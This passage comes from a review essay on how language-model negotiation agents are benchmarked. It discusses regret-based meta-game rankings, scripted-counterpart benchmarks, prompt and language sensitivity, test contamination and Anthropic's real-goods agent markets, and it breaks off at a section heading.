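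o3-mini also led on welfare and fairness. An agent can be hard to beat without being good for its opponents, as the insistent agent shows, so this is a separate finding. One possible explanation is that many agents lost points through plain mistakes, such as accepting offers they should have refused. Avoiding these could improve an agent's own score and the joint result at once.

The welfare figures can mislead because the players already have good alternatives to a deal. If both always walked away at once, they would get 75% of the highest possible total payoff, so bargaining can add at most 25 percentage points. A result of 87% captures 48% of that possible gain, and a result of 83% captures 32%. The first gain is 1.5 times the second, although the welfare figures differ by only four points. Both results leave more than half of the possible gain unclaimed. Regret avoids this problem because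 it is the difference between two payoffs, so any amount included in both cancels out.

The ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. Newer comparisons cover much stronger models but use different games, so none of them directly updates it. *PieArena* (2026) uses negotiation cases from business schools. It screened 326 chat models and ran more than 25,000 negotiations between the agents it selected. It also collected 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. GPT-5 matched or outperformed the trained students.

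*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measures models' general capability by their ratings on LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. The stronger agents' play turned from fair to exploitative at some point within the range of current leading models, so o3-mini's successors may not combine strength with fairness as it did.

The IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026) invited people and agents to compete in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion during August 2026, for prizes totalling $6,000. Its leaderboard ranks each account by its best agent's score. That is reasonable for a contest, but it favours entrants who submit many agents, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

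### Objections to meta-games

Regret depends on which agents are in the comparison. Without the insistent agent, the other two agents in the worked example earn 7 points against everyone, and the careless agent's regret falls from 2 to zero. It still accepts almost anything, but no remaining opponent takes advantage of this. Smithline and colleagues similarly found that a rigid Tough strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Zero regret therefore means only that no agent in the set would have done better against the equilibrium mix, though an agent outside the set might have.

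*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) takes results for 13 language models from *GLEE* and recalculates the equilibrium for different sets of available models. It tests whether making one more model available can be a way to manipulate a market. Anyone ranking agents should likewise repeat the analysis with different sets and report which results hold across them. Including scripted agents with extreme behaviour also helps, even if nobody would use them in a real negotiation. Konicki and colleagues go further by training new strategies to beat the current equilibrium and adding them to the game model.

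Liang and Xu's benchmark is an exact equilibrium of the bargaining game itself, so it does not depend on the choice of agents. But the pool game is too large to solve exactly.

Games with several equilibria are a harder problem. Suppose agents X and Y have learnt different bargaining conventions, so that each averages 7 points with its own copy and 4 with the other. If everyone uses the same agent, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the unused agent has a regret of 3. In a third equilibrium, half of the opponents are X and half are Y, both agents average 5.5 points, and neither has regret.

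The maximum-entropy rule selects the even mix. Li and Wellman favour the rule because it rewards agents that can cope with a variety of sensible opponents. But the even mix is not a prediction of what people would use. If slightly more than half of them used X, X would do better than Y, and others would have a reason to switch to X. The even mix is also worse for everyone than if they all used X or all used Y. Reporting regret at each equilibrium would show that X and Y each do well when paired with themselves and poorly when paired with each other, which a single figure would not show.

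Even if a game has only one equilibrium, an agent's actual opponents may not play it. Li and Wellman accept that regret should be calculated against flawed opponents of a particular kind if there is reason to expect them. A firm that knew its suppliers used careless agents would do best with an insistent agent. Low regret is therefore a reason to choose an agent only for negotiating with opponents who have also chosen well, though this isn't a flaw in the method.

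Simulation also requires many games. Ten players from each of 17 methods make 170 players and 14,535 pairings, including each player against a copy of itself. At 20,000 games per pairing, that is about 290 million games for each setting. Small neural networks can play that many, but a language model has to generate text on every turn. *PieArena* contains only slightly more negotiations in total than Li and Wellman ran for a single pairing.

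The number of games limits how small a difference a study can detect. If scores in single games have a standard deviation of 3 points, an average over 100 games has a standard error of 0.3, compared with about 0.02 for 20,000 games. A study with 100 games per pairing could not have distinguished Li and Wellman's top four methods, whose regrets differed by less than 0.1. Large gaps, such as those between o3-mini and its rivals, take far fewer games to detect. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of agents, although adding an agent later requires only the pairings that include it.

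Researchers have also used language-model meta-games outside bargaining. *CoopEval* (2026) lets each player choose a language model to play social dilemmas, games in which each side gains by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. It compares the payoffs with those from the dilemma's own equilibrium and from full cooperation. This comparison is useful because an equilibrium among agents can still be bad for all of them.

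### A counterpart that the evaluator understands

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* that when language models are tested against one another, nobody can tell how much of a bad result came from the agent and how much from its opponent. Their benchmark, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), instead uses a scripted opponent whose type the evaluator knows and the agent has to infer.

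The agent and the counterpart haggle over one price. The counterpart has a limit beyond which it will never trade, a level of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It is more likely to accept as an offer improves, as the deadline approaches and if it is urgent. Otherwise it usually moves part of the way towards its limit:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + a random amount.

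If λ were 0.2, a seller with a limit of $40 that last asked for $80 would next ask for about $72. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ, while an aggressive stance lowers it. A language model puts the counterpart's decisions into words but cannot change them.

The counterparts come from six families. Some reveal their stance in their messages and others do not, and some respond more to the agent's recent actions. Two more families test the agent with noisy behaviour or heavy pressure. In a third of the games, no price suits both sides, so the agent should leave without a deal. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models and three simple scripts through the same 1,800 games. The scripts conceded a fixed 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit. The results below are for games where a deal was possible.

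| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| Script conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The newer models have similar deal rates. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached the most deals of any language model but gained much less from them than Claude Opus 4.6 did from its own. All three scripts beat GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. It reached only about half the possible deals and kept 36.3% of the gain in those, and multiplying the two figures gives its overall score of 18.9%. GLM-5.1 did nearly as well as Opus but broke important rules in 1.3% of its games, for example by agreeing to a price beyond its own limit.

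Because the counterpart's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could calculate a near-optimal way to play against it. To find out why agents fell short of that standard, they had each agent play normally, then with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, and then with the type itself. An improvement at the second stage suggests that the agent had been drawing poor inferences, and an improvement at the third suggests that uncertainty had held it back. Any remaining gap suggests that the agent cannot act well even with complete information.

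For Claude Opus 4.6, 18% of the gap came from inference, 53% from uncertainty and 29% from poor use of the information. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% came from poor use of the information, so better guesses about its opponent would hardly have helped. For Claude Opus 4.7, 1% came from inference and 130% from uncertainty, which leaves −31% for poor use of the information. The negative share means the model beat the supposedly optimal policy once it knew its opponent's type. Zhang and colleagues calculated that policy on a simplified grid, and it has to work from probabilities, so it is a useful reference point but not an upper limit on performance.

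The breakdown showed weaknesses that a ranking would have missed. The leading models' estimates of the counterpart's type did not improve over ten rounds, and in some cases got worse. All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, though for four of them the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them.

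Eleven of the models also negotiated with price ranges based on 831 Amazon products. The ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. In a version that added business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592 over 192 negotiations, compared with $48,776 for the best script. Small errors mattered more when each negotiation's result carried over to the next. In runs where models started with $100 and paid operating costs, five models finished with averages between $380 and $443. GPT-4o-mini finished with about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its runs.

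*TERMS-Bench* needs only one set of games per agent, so the number of games does not grow with the square of the number of agents. Its weakness is that the results depend on the designers' assumptions about how counterparts behave. If the scripted counterpart played like the accommodating agent in the worked example, the insistent agent would rank first and the careless agent would score as high as the accommodating one. The six families reduce this risk, but none of them changes its strategy when insistent agents become common, as opponents in a meta-game can. The benchmark also covers only price, so it cannot test whether an agent finds trades across several items. Zhang and colleagues list multi-issue negotiation and human studies among the next steps.

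Agents built for negotiation can also serve as competitors. In the coloured-chip game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, statistical agents that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule achieved up to 80% of the best possible gain. Language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) achieved 62%, and people achieved 59%.

### Language models against older kinds of negotiator

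A tournament from November 2026 compared language models with a wider range of such programs. It simulated a freight market in which shippers pay carriers to move goods (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*). Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at the same time, for up to twelve turns. A matching procedure then used the agreed prices to pair each shipper with at most one carrier, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the business to a rival.

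The main tournament had nine kinds of program and no language models. The programs included simple concession rules, programs that calculate the best next offer, and programs trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. In the balanced market, all nine appeared on both sides. In the other two markets, either the carriers or the shippers were reduced to seven, and the two programs left out rotated through all 36 possible pairs. The table shows the share of negotiations in which each of five carriers won business and its average margin above the route's reference price.

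| Carrier | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates an optimiser (ML2) | 79%, $98.50 | 84%, $111.90 | 62%, $65.10 |
| Trained without rivals (RL) | 62%, $90.40 | 84%, $142.00 | 16%, $40.80 |
| Optimises each offer (OPT2) | 80%, $83.50 | 91%, $113.80 | 69%, $64.40 |
| Trained against rivals (RL2) | 92%, $28.70 | 93%, $35.50 | 92%, $36.40 |
| Simple rules (R) | 93%, −$45.80 | 93%, −$18.50 | 94%, −$62.10 |

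RL had trained in one-to-one negotiations, where all that mattered was agreeing on a good price. It did best of all when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it won business only 16% of the time, because shippers could choose cheaper carriers. Its average margin was still the fifth highest of nine, so the low match rate alone understates its performance. RL2 had trained against rivals and won business reliably, but it earned little. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, because RL2 never had to take account of several negotiations at once during training.

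No program led in every market and role. OPT2 and ML2 were among the best carriers in the balanced market but seventh and eighth of nine as shippers, though most differences among the shippers were too small to be reliable. When carriers were scarce, no shipper did significantly better than any other. How much a sophisticated strategy helps also depends on the kind of game. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Dave de Jonge in which MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four editions of the ANAC competition.

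The researchers tested language models one at a time in a smaller market, each against three rivals on its own side: R, OPT2 and ML2. They tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in both roles, for 40 simulated days each. Against OPT2 and ML2, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a statistically significant margin, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and another four were inconclusive.

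Two of the four wins over R are misleading. R lost about $61 a day on average in this test, so a carrier could beat it by winning no business and scoring zero. DeepSeek-R1 70B beat R while winning business on only 3% of days. It usually ran past the 90-second time limit because it was too large for the memory of the test's single graphics card. A faster machine might have produced a different result.

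Llama 3.3 70B was the strongest language model. As a shipper it earned an average of $1,264, more than R ($1,163), OPT2 ($1,149) or ML2 ($1,118), although 40 days were too few to rule out chance. Its results alone are a reason not to generalize from the 32 losses to all language models. The models were also old by November 2026, each had only one prompt, and the researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, an interest they disclose.

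The newer models in *TERMS-Bench* comfortably beat its scripted opponents, but those scripts concede by a fixed percentage and don't predict the other side's behavior. OPT2 fits a trend to its opponent's offers and calculates the most profitable reply. Neither study tests current leading models against a program like OPT2, and both cover only price.

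## Whether the scores measure negotiating skill

A low score shows that an agent did badly in one bargaining game. To conclude that it negotiates badly, a researcher must assume that the agent understood the offers, that the result came from the model rather than from its instructions, that different wording or software would have produced much the same result, and that the model had not already learned the test. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt, though this matters less to someone who only wants a good deal.

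### Did the agent understand the offer?

Smithline and colleagues found that, against an opponent that offered one low-value item, two agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted offers worth less than their outside option in roughly half of their turns. Accepting ends the game, so this per-turn rate understates how often an agent ends up with a bad deal. If the chance is the same on every turn, the agent will have taken a bad deal by its second turn 75% of the time and by its third 87.5% of the time. It would have earned more by walking away, which takes no bargaining skill.

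In one transcript, the model valued a bundle at 495 when it was worth 7. This was a bookkeeping error, similar to GPT-4o mini counting an offer worth 14 points as 23. Anyone who believed the bundle was worth 495 would have been right to accept, so it would be misleading to call the agent too generous or too easily pressured.

Whether the agent miscounted or bargained poorly may not matter to the person it represents. If A has an outside option worth 4 points and its agent settles for a single book, A loses 3 points either way. But it matters to anyone trying to fix the agent or predict how it will do elsewhere. A short program could calculate the value of each offer and block any acceptance below the outside option. If this removed most of the losses, the agent's main problem was arithmetic. Any losses that remained would be better evidence of poor bargaining.

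These errors also raise the opponent's score. An agent that offers one low-value item and gets nearly the whole pool gains in a meta-game ranking without persuading anyone. Newer models make fewer such mistakes. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's main experiment made no loss-making deals, although Claude Sonnet 5 still tried to accept some losing offers in Erdogan and colleagues' trading game.

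Keeping careful track of terms does not guarantee good results either. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), models negotiated one or two issues in settings such as a rental agreement, and each side had a private table of payoffs. Before each message, the agent wrote a private note of the terms it would accept, so the researchers could check whether its offers matched its notes and whether the two sides' final notes matched each other. They counted a "soft" agreement if the final notes matched and a "hard" one if both sides had also used a set phrase to confirm the deal. The table shows results for five models from 2023, each playing copies of itself.

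| Model | Messages within the word limit | Soft agreements | Hard agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-2 | 9% | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 46% | 40% |
| command | 42% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 28% | 19% |
| chat-bison | 99% | 19% | 10% |

GPT-4 kept to every word limit, and its offers were the most consistent with its notes, but it seldom reached agreement. When it did, and both sides wanted the same outcome, it got 99% of the possible payoff. It was therefore good at finding the best terms but poor at closing deals. These results come from only about 15 runs per game because GPT-4 was expensive to run.

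Which of claude-2 and GPT-3.5 ranks higher depends on whether the scoring requires the set phrase that confirms a deal. Omitting the phrase is a failure to follow instructions, and claude-2 may have bargained well until then. But the omission would matter in practice, because an agent that finds acceptable terms for a landlord and never confirms them hasn't secured a tenant.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that joint gains and the exploitation of weaker agents both rose with models' general ability, which may therefore explain much of the variation in scores. This does not make the scores wrong, because reading rules correctly and keeping track of numbers are part of negotiating. But to show that a game measures a separate bargaining skill, researchers would need to find consistent differences between models of similar general ability. Similar scores can also come from different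 strategies, as they did for people and language models in the coloured-chip game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*.

### The model and its instructions

Smithline and colleagues wrote prompts at seven levels, so each agent in their study is a model combined with a particular set of instructions. The more help the instructions give, the less the score reveals about what the model could have worked out by itself. For example, a model that is told to compare every offer with the outside option might never have done so without the prompt.

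*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt with instructions on how to bargain. Before each decision, the model must calculate what the current offer is worth, what share of the whole pool that is, and what it could realistically get by refusing and making the next proposal. It is also advised to open with an ambitious demand, to infer the other side's preferences from its offers and refusals, and not to accept an offer merely because it is reasonable.

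The prompt includes the line "Every point the opponent gets is a point you didn't get," which is false in this kind of game. In the running example, if A and B move from the even split to the deal in which A takes only the hats, A gains 1 point and B gains 3. A model that acted on this line would have no reason to look for such a deal. Although the prompt also suggests claiming items that the opponent may consider worthless, which is half of logrolling, a model that bargained hard and missed good trades might be following its instructions.

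The game allowed ten rounds, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no payoff without a deal. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-32B, and played 100 combinations of pool and values twice, with each side opening once. A single model playing against a copy of itself earned an average of 41% of the pool's value. This is a poor result, because each side would have averaged 50% if the opener had always demanded the whole pool and the other side had always accepted. Delay, failed negotiations and wasteful divisions could all have contributed to the shortfall, and the advice to hold out may have made delay and failure more common. Repeating the games with a plainer prompt would show how much effect the advice had.

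Li, Li and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed how many copies of the model worked on each move. In one arrangement, three copies each proposed a move, saw the others' proposals and then voted, which raised the average from 41.00% to 44.08%. Their method, CLEARS, breaks the proposals into separate claims, has the copies judge each claim and writes a new proposal from the results. It averaged 45.24% but used 19 times as much text as the single model. If individual negotiation results had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, an average over 200 negotiations would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so even the gain from CLEARS might be partly luck.

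The extra copies helped mainly by preserving good proposals. CLEARS improved on the best of the three initial proposals in 11.2% of decisions and did worse in 15.2%. The three-way debate improved on the best initial proposal in 4.0% of decisions and did worse in 24.5%. A single model therefore often had a good proposal but could not reliably tell that it was the best.

A firm that uses a negotiating agent will write instructions for it and may have several copies check each move, so the score of the whole system is the right score for the firm to use. But that score should not be credited to the model alone. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that each model would probably do better with prompts tailored to it, so giving every model the same prompt does not make a comparison neutral. Softmax's league, where every entrant uses Claude, compares only prompts. To compare models, researchers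 could run each one with several prompts and report all the results.

An agent's partner can also affect measures that seem to describe the agent alone. In the experiment by Davidson and colleagues, claude-2 kept 8% of its private notes within the word limit when it played copies of itself and 37% when it played other models. GPT-4's figure fell from 100% to 78%. The researchers suggest that strong models could teach weaker ones, but the changes may be an effect of averaging. If the figures for games between different models average both players' results, claude-2's would be about 39% and GPT-4's about 74% even if no model had changed its behaviour.

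### Changes of wording, language and code

Abdelnabi and colleagues published a widely used negotiation benchmark in 2024. Six parties with private scores negotiate five issues in a project, such as the height of a tower. After 24 rounds of proposals, the leading party proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, get their minimum score. Of the 720 possible deals in the basic game, 55 meet this condition.

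Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the work with other models and checked the code. The table shows how often three of these models succeeded in 20 runs of each game. The reworded game has the same scores as the basic one but a different description. The last column shows results for simple scripted agents. On its turn, each agent adjusts an earlier proposal, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the proposal meets that agent's own minimum.

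| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Basic, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% | – |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

With only 20 runs, a success rate can easily be off by 10 points, so Mistral-Small's fall from 80% to 60% after the rewording could be chance, but its fall to zero in game 3 could not. Someone choosing between Mistral-Small and GPT-4o mini would probably pick Mistral-Small after testing only the basic game and GPT-4o mini after testing only game 3. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support using the benchmark to compare models objectively. That may be too strong, since Qwen2.5-72B came first among the three models in four of the five games and was only 10 points behind in the other.

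The script does not read or write messages, yet it beat GPT-4o mini in all four games where both played. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues note that a script like this can solve the game's mathematics without the bluffing or strategic silence that people use. The success rate may therefore measure how well agents search for a deal that meets everyone's minimum more than how well they persuade each other. Two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, succeeded in 90% and 95% of the basic games, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models.

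Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tested 16 versions of the prompt, covering every combination of four optional elements: previous deals, other parties' preferences, candidate proposals and planning. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5%, when the prompt omitted only the element about other parties' preferences, to 65%, when it omitted all four. Qwen2.5-72B's rate stayed between 80% and 95%, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

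The ranking of the two models depended on the definition of success rather than on the prompt. Qwen was ahead in all 16 prompt versions when a deal needed only near-unanimity. When a deal had to meet all six parties' minimums, GPT-4o mini was level or ahead in every version, with 27 such deals in 320 runs compared with Qwen's 5.

Instructions about character can affect scores more than either. When the researchers told all six parties to be greedy, Qwen's success rate in the basic game fell from 85% to 15%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 55% to 50%. Qwen's drop could mean that it follows such instructions more faithfully, in which case the lower score doesn't show less skill.

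Sensitivity to wording can be a weakness in an agent. A competent human negotiator would think about the other side's preferences even if the briefing didn't mention them. If GPT-4o mini needs a reminder to do so, its low score without one is informative, provided the researcher also reports the higher scores with the reminder. Faults in the testing software, however, reveal nothing about the agent.

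The original code contained several faults of this kind. The benchmark records how often agents reveal their secret scores, but most of the "leaks" that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues saw occurred because a model left out the tags marking its public answer, and the program then showed its private text to everyone. The code also lowered the leading party's minimum by 10 points. If that party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program substituted its last valid one, which could turn a failure into a success. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think these faults invalidate the original results, because GPT-4 followed the format, but the faults could mislead anyone testing weaker models.

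Researchers mostly run these tests in English. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares English with Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati in 4,320 games. Four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) each played every other model in both roles. The rules stayed in English, with an added instruction to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. The table shows results for 360 games per language in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of 100.

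| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

Acceptance rates were statistically significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and first offers in Punjabi differed significantly from those in every other language. But the English games had no added instruction about language, so some of the difference from English may come from being told to "bargain" in a particular way. The gap between Punjabi and Hindi is better evidence, because those two prompts differed only in the name of the language.

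Sinha and colleagues repeated this game with two rewordings of the instruction and with a version in the language's own script. First offers averaged 37.4 to 41.1 in Punjabi across the versions, and 41.4 to 46.4 in the other languages. The share of games in which the proposer ended up with more was less stable, at 70.8% in Punjabi with one wording and between 52.2% and 56.7% with the others.

Language made less difference when agents haggled over a price. The split between buyer and seller did not differ significantly between languages, and agreement rates ranged from 97.1% in English to 100% in Hindi. In the third game, where players exchanged two kinds of resource, they traded an average of 16.1 units in English and 18.6 to 18.8 in the other languages. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as richer exploration in a cooperative setting. But they scored each player by the units it held at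 the end, and the two players' averages add up to 60 in every language. Trading more units could not raise that total, so the result does not show whether language affects how well agents find trades that help both sides, a skill the pool game requires.

Sinha and colleagues also told the models not to reason step by step, which they considered necessary to isolate the effect of language. Models that can reason before answering might vary less between languages. Until someone tests this, an average from English games is weak evidence of how an agent would bargain in Punjabi.

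### Has the model already learned the test?

The dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected and their file of game instances have been public for years, so both may well be in the training data of a language model trained on much of the public web. Developers keep many details of their training secret, and Davidson and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to establish whether a model was trained on a given benchmark. *MASTraceBench* cites the risk of models being trained on test data in its criticism of fixed, widely reused test sets.

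Remembering the file could give a player an unfair advantage, because each instance contains both players' values. In the running example, if only two instances in the file had the same pool and the same values for A, a model that remembered them could narrow B's 14 possible valuations to two before the first offer. Remembering the dialogues might not help, and could even lower a score, because the network that Lewis and colleagues trained to imitate them compromised too readily.

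A researcher can check whether an agent has memorised published games by comparing its scores on them with its scores on new games drawn by the same rules. Many tests avoid the problem by using only new games. Softmax changes the pool, the values and the pairings for every match, and gives entrants aliases so that nobody can prepare for a particular opponent. Davidson and colleagues also recommend generating new games rather than keeping a set of questions secret, because secrecy would make the results harder for others to check.

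New draws do not change the format, however. Softmax's games still involve books, hats and balls, with a pool worth exactly 10 points to each player. The 10-point rule leaves only 14 possible valuations for B, compared with 1,331 if each of B's three values could be any whole number from 0 to 10. A model that had read about "Deal or No Deal" could use this rule even if the prompt did not mention it.

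Generating new scenarios automatically doesn't guarantee variety either. All five original games in Abdelnabi and colleagues' benchmark concern a construction project. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the benchmark's own prompt to generate ten more, and those were all about construction projects too. After they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, it produced other settings, including a military budget and the planning of a conference. But a game with a new setting can still have the same underlying problem.

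A model that learned about logrolling from books is not cheating by using it, since people take courses to learn the same thing and it is useful in many negotiations. But knowing that the other side's values add up to 10 is useful only in this game. A researcher could separate the two kinds of knowledge by renaming the items, giving the players different and undisclosed totals, and adding outside options. If the score fell, the model might have memorised the old format, or the new game might be harder. Testing people or a scripted agent on both versions would give some idea of how much harder it was.

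## Whether the results carry over to real deals

Suppose A and B are a brother and sister dividing their late uncle's three books, two hats and antique ball, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate. The arithmetic of the pool game still applies, but the game leaves out six things that could change the result:

- Nobody has written down what the items are worth to A, so A's agent has to find out.
- B's agent may propose something outside the pool, such as driving A's share across town.
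- The two will deal with each other again, so a trick now may cost something later.
- Somebody has to hand the items over, and may fail to.
- A cousin may have a claim as well.
- A can phone the agent halfway through and change its instructions.

Researchers have studied all six to some extent, though mostly in simulations. Two experiments by Anthropic used people's own belongings.

### A market with real belongings

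Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them individually for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted items in the company's chat software, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without consulting anyone.

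Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees met and exchanged goods for only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic compared the models on the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In one case, a broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

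People barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Unfair deals in opposite directions could also average out near 4, but other answers showed a similar pattern. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be due to chance. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains, which favours using games with known payoffs.

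The comparison between the models is less realistic than the market as a whole. Every agent in the real run used Opus, so the price differences between models come from runs whose deals nobody carried out. Participants did not know which run was real when they rated the results. Anthropic also notes that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the figures partly reflect its choice of trading partners. Most of the bargaining was about price, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether agents can find trades across several issues.

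### What an agent does not know about its own side

Agents in the pool game know exactly what each item is worth to the player they represent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) tested agents that had to find this out. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Claude agents then pitched and swapped the books on a trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic used the rankings to score the agents.

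The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their person's on 61% of the 45 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it still means an agent got about 18 pairs wrong. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

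When an agent has the wrong values, bargaining skill can even do harm. In the running example, a book is worth 1 point to A, a hat 3 and the ball 1. Suppose A's agent believes that each book and the ball are worth 2 points and a hat 1. If it bargains very well, it may win all three books and the ball, which it counts as 8 points. A gets only 4 points from them and B gets 2 from the hats. Their combined score of 6 is the lowest of all 24 allocations. A weaker bargainer that settled for the even split would have got A 5 points.

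A person may also leave out a crucial fact when briefing their agent. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know about the first snowboard.

There is good evidence that this omission matters, at least for personal goods. It probably matters less to a freight company that knows its costs to the dollar, though even a company may struggle to express all its preferences as points. *PieArena*, which also assigns the values, acknowledges that real preferences may not simply add up across issues, and that some people refuse to trade safety for any amount of money.

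### The effect of instructions

In Project Deal, some people asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, and others told them to start with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price after adjusting for the owners' asking prices. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

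Other studies have found that instructions matter a good deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts differed. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair sale, a tenancy agreement and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The tenancy agreement and job offer each involved several issues.

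GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, from 0 to 100. Warmer agents reached more deals, and in multi-issue cases they also earned more points. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points, while more dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. The winning prompt combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI.

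*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* summarises a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that traded on their behalf. Outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. In Liang and Xu's experiment, changing the patience stated in the prompt moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Project Deal measured the effect of instructions imprecisely. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more on average, with a p-value of 0.778 (the probability of a difference at least that large if instructions had no effect). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. The $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers lies inside that range, so the experiment cannot rule out that aggressive instructions save a buyer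 as much as a better model does.

What counts as an instruction also matters. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of only $0.95, which could be chance. But a high asking price is itself an instruction, and perhaps the most useful one a seller can give. The aggressive sellers may also have owned more valuable things. Liang and Xu likewise changed a number in the prompt. Numbers that tell an agent what to aim for may affect the split more than requests for a certain manner. The agents could follow requests about manner, since one employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy and it did so throughout.

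The experiments also differed in how much instructions could affect the results. The competition's entrants refined their prompts over several days to win prizes, while Anthropic's employees made a remark or two in an interview. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more closely than other OpenAI models in their pilot tests, so they would have found smaller effects with a model that followed them less closely. In an open market, a buyer who dislikes an aggressive seller can also go elsewhere, which limits how much the seller can gain by being aggressive.

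Whether instructions matter as much as models depends on how different the instructions and the models are, so these results don't show that this is true in general. Project Swap is better evidence on this point than Project Deal, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself. But Haiku and Opus were the smallest and strongest models in one company's range, and two neighbouring models would have differed less. A prompt that told an agent to accept any offer would presumably affect the results more than almost any difference between models.

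### When the other side is a person

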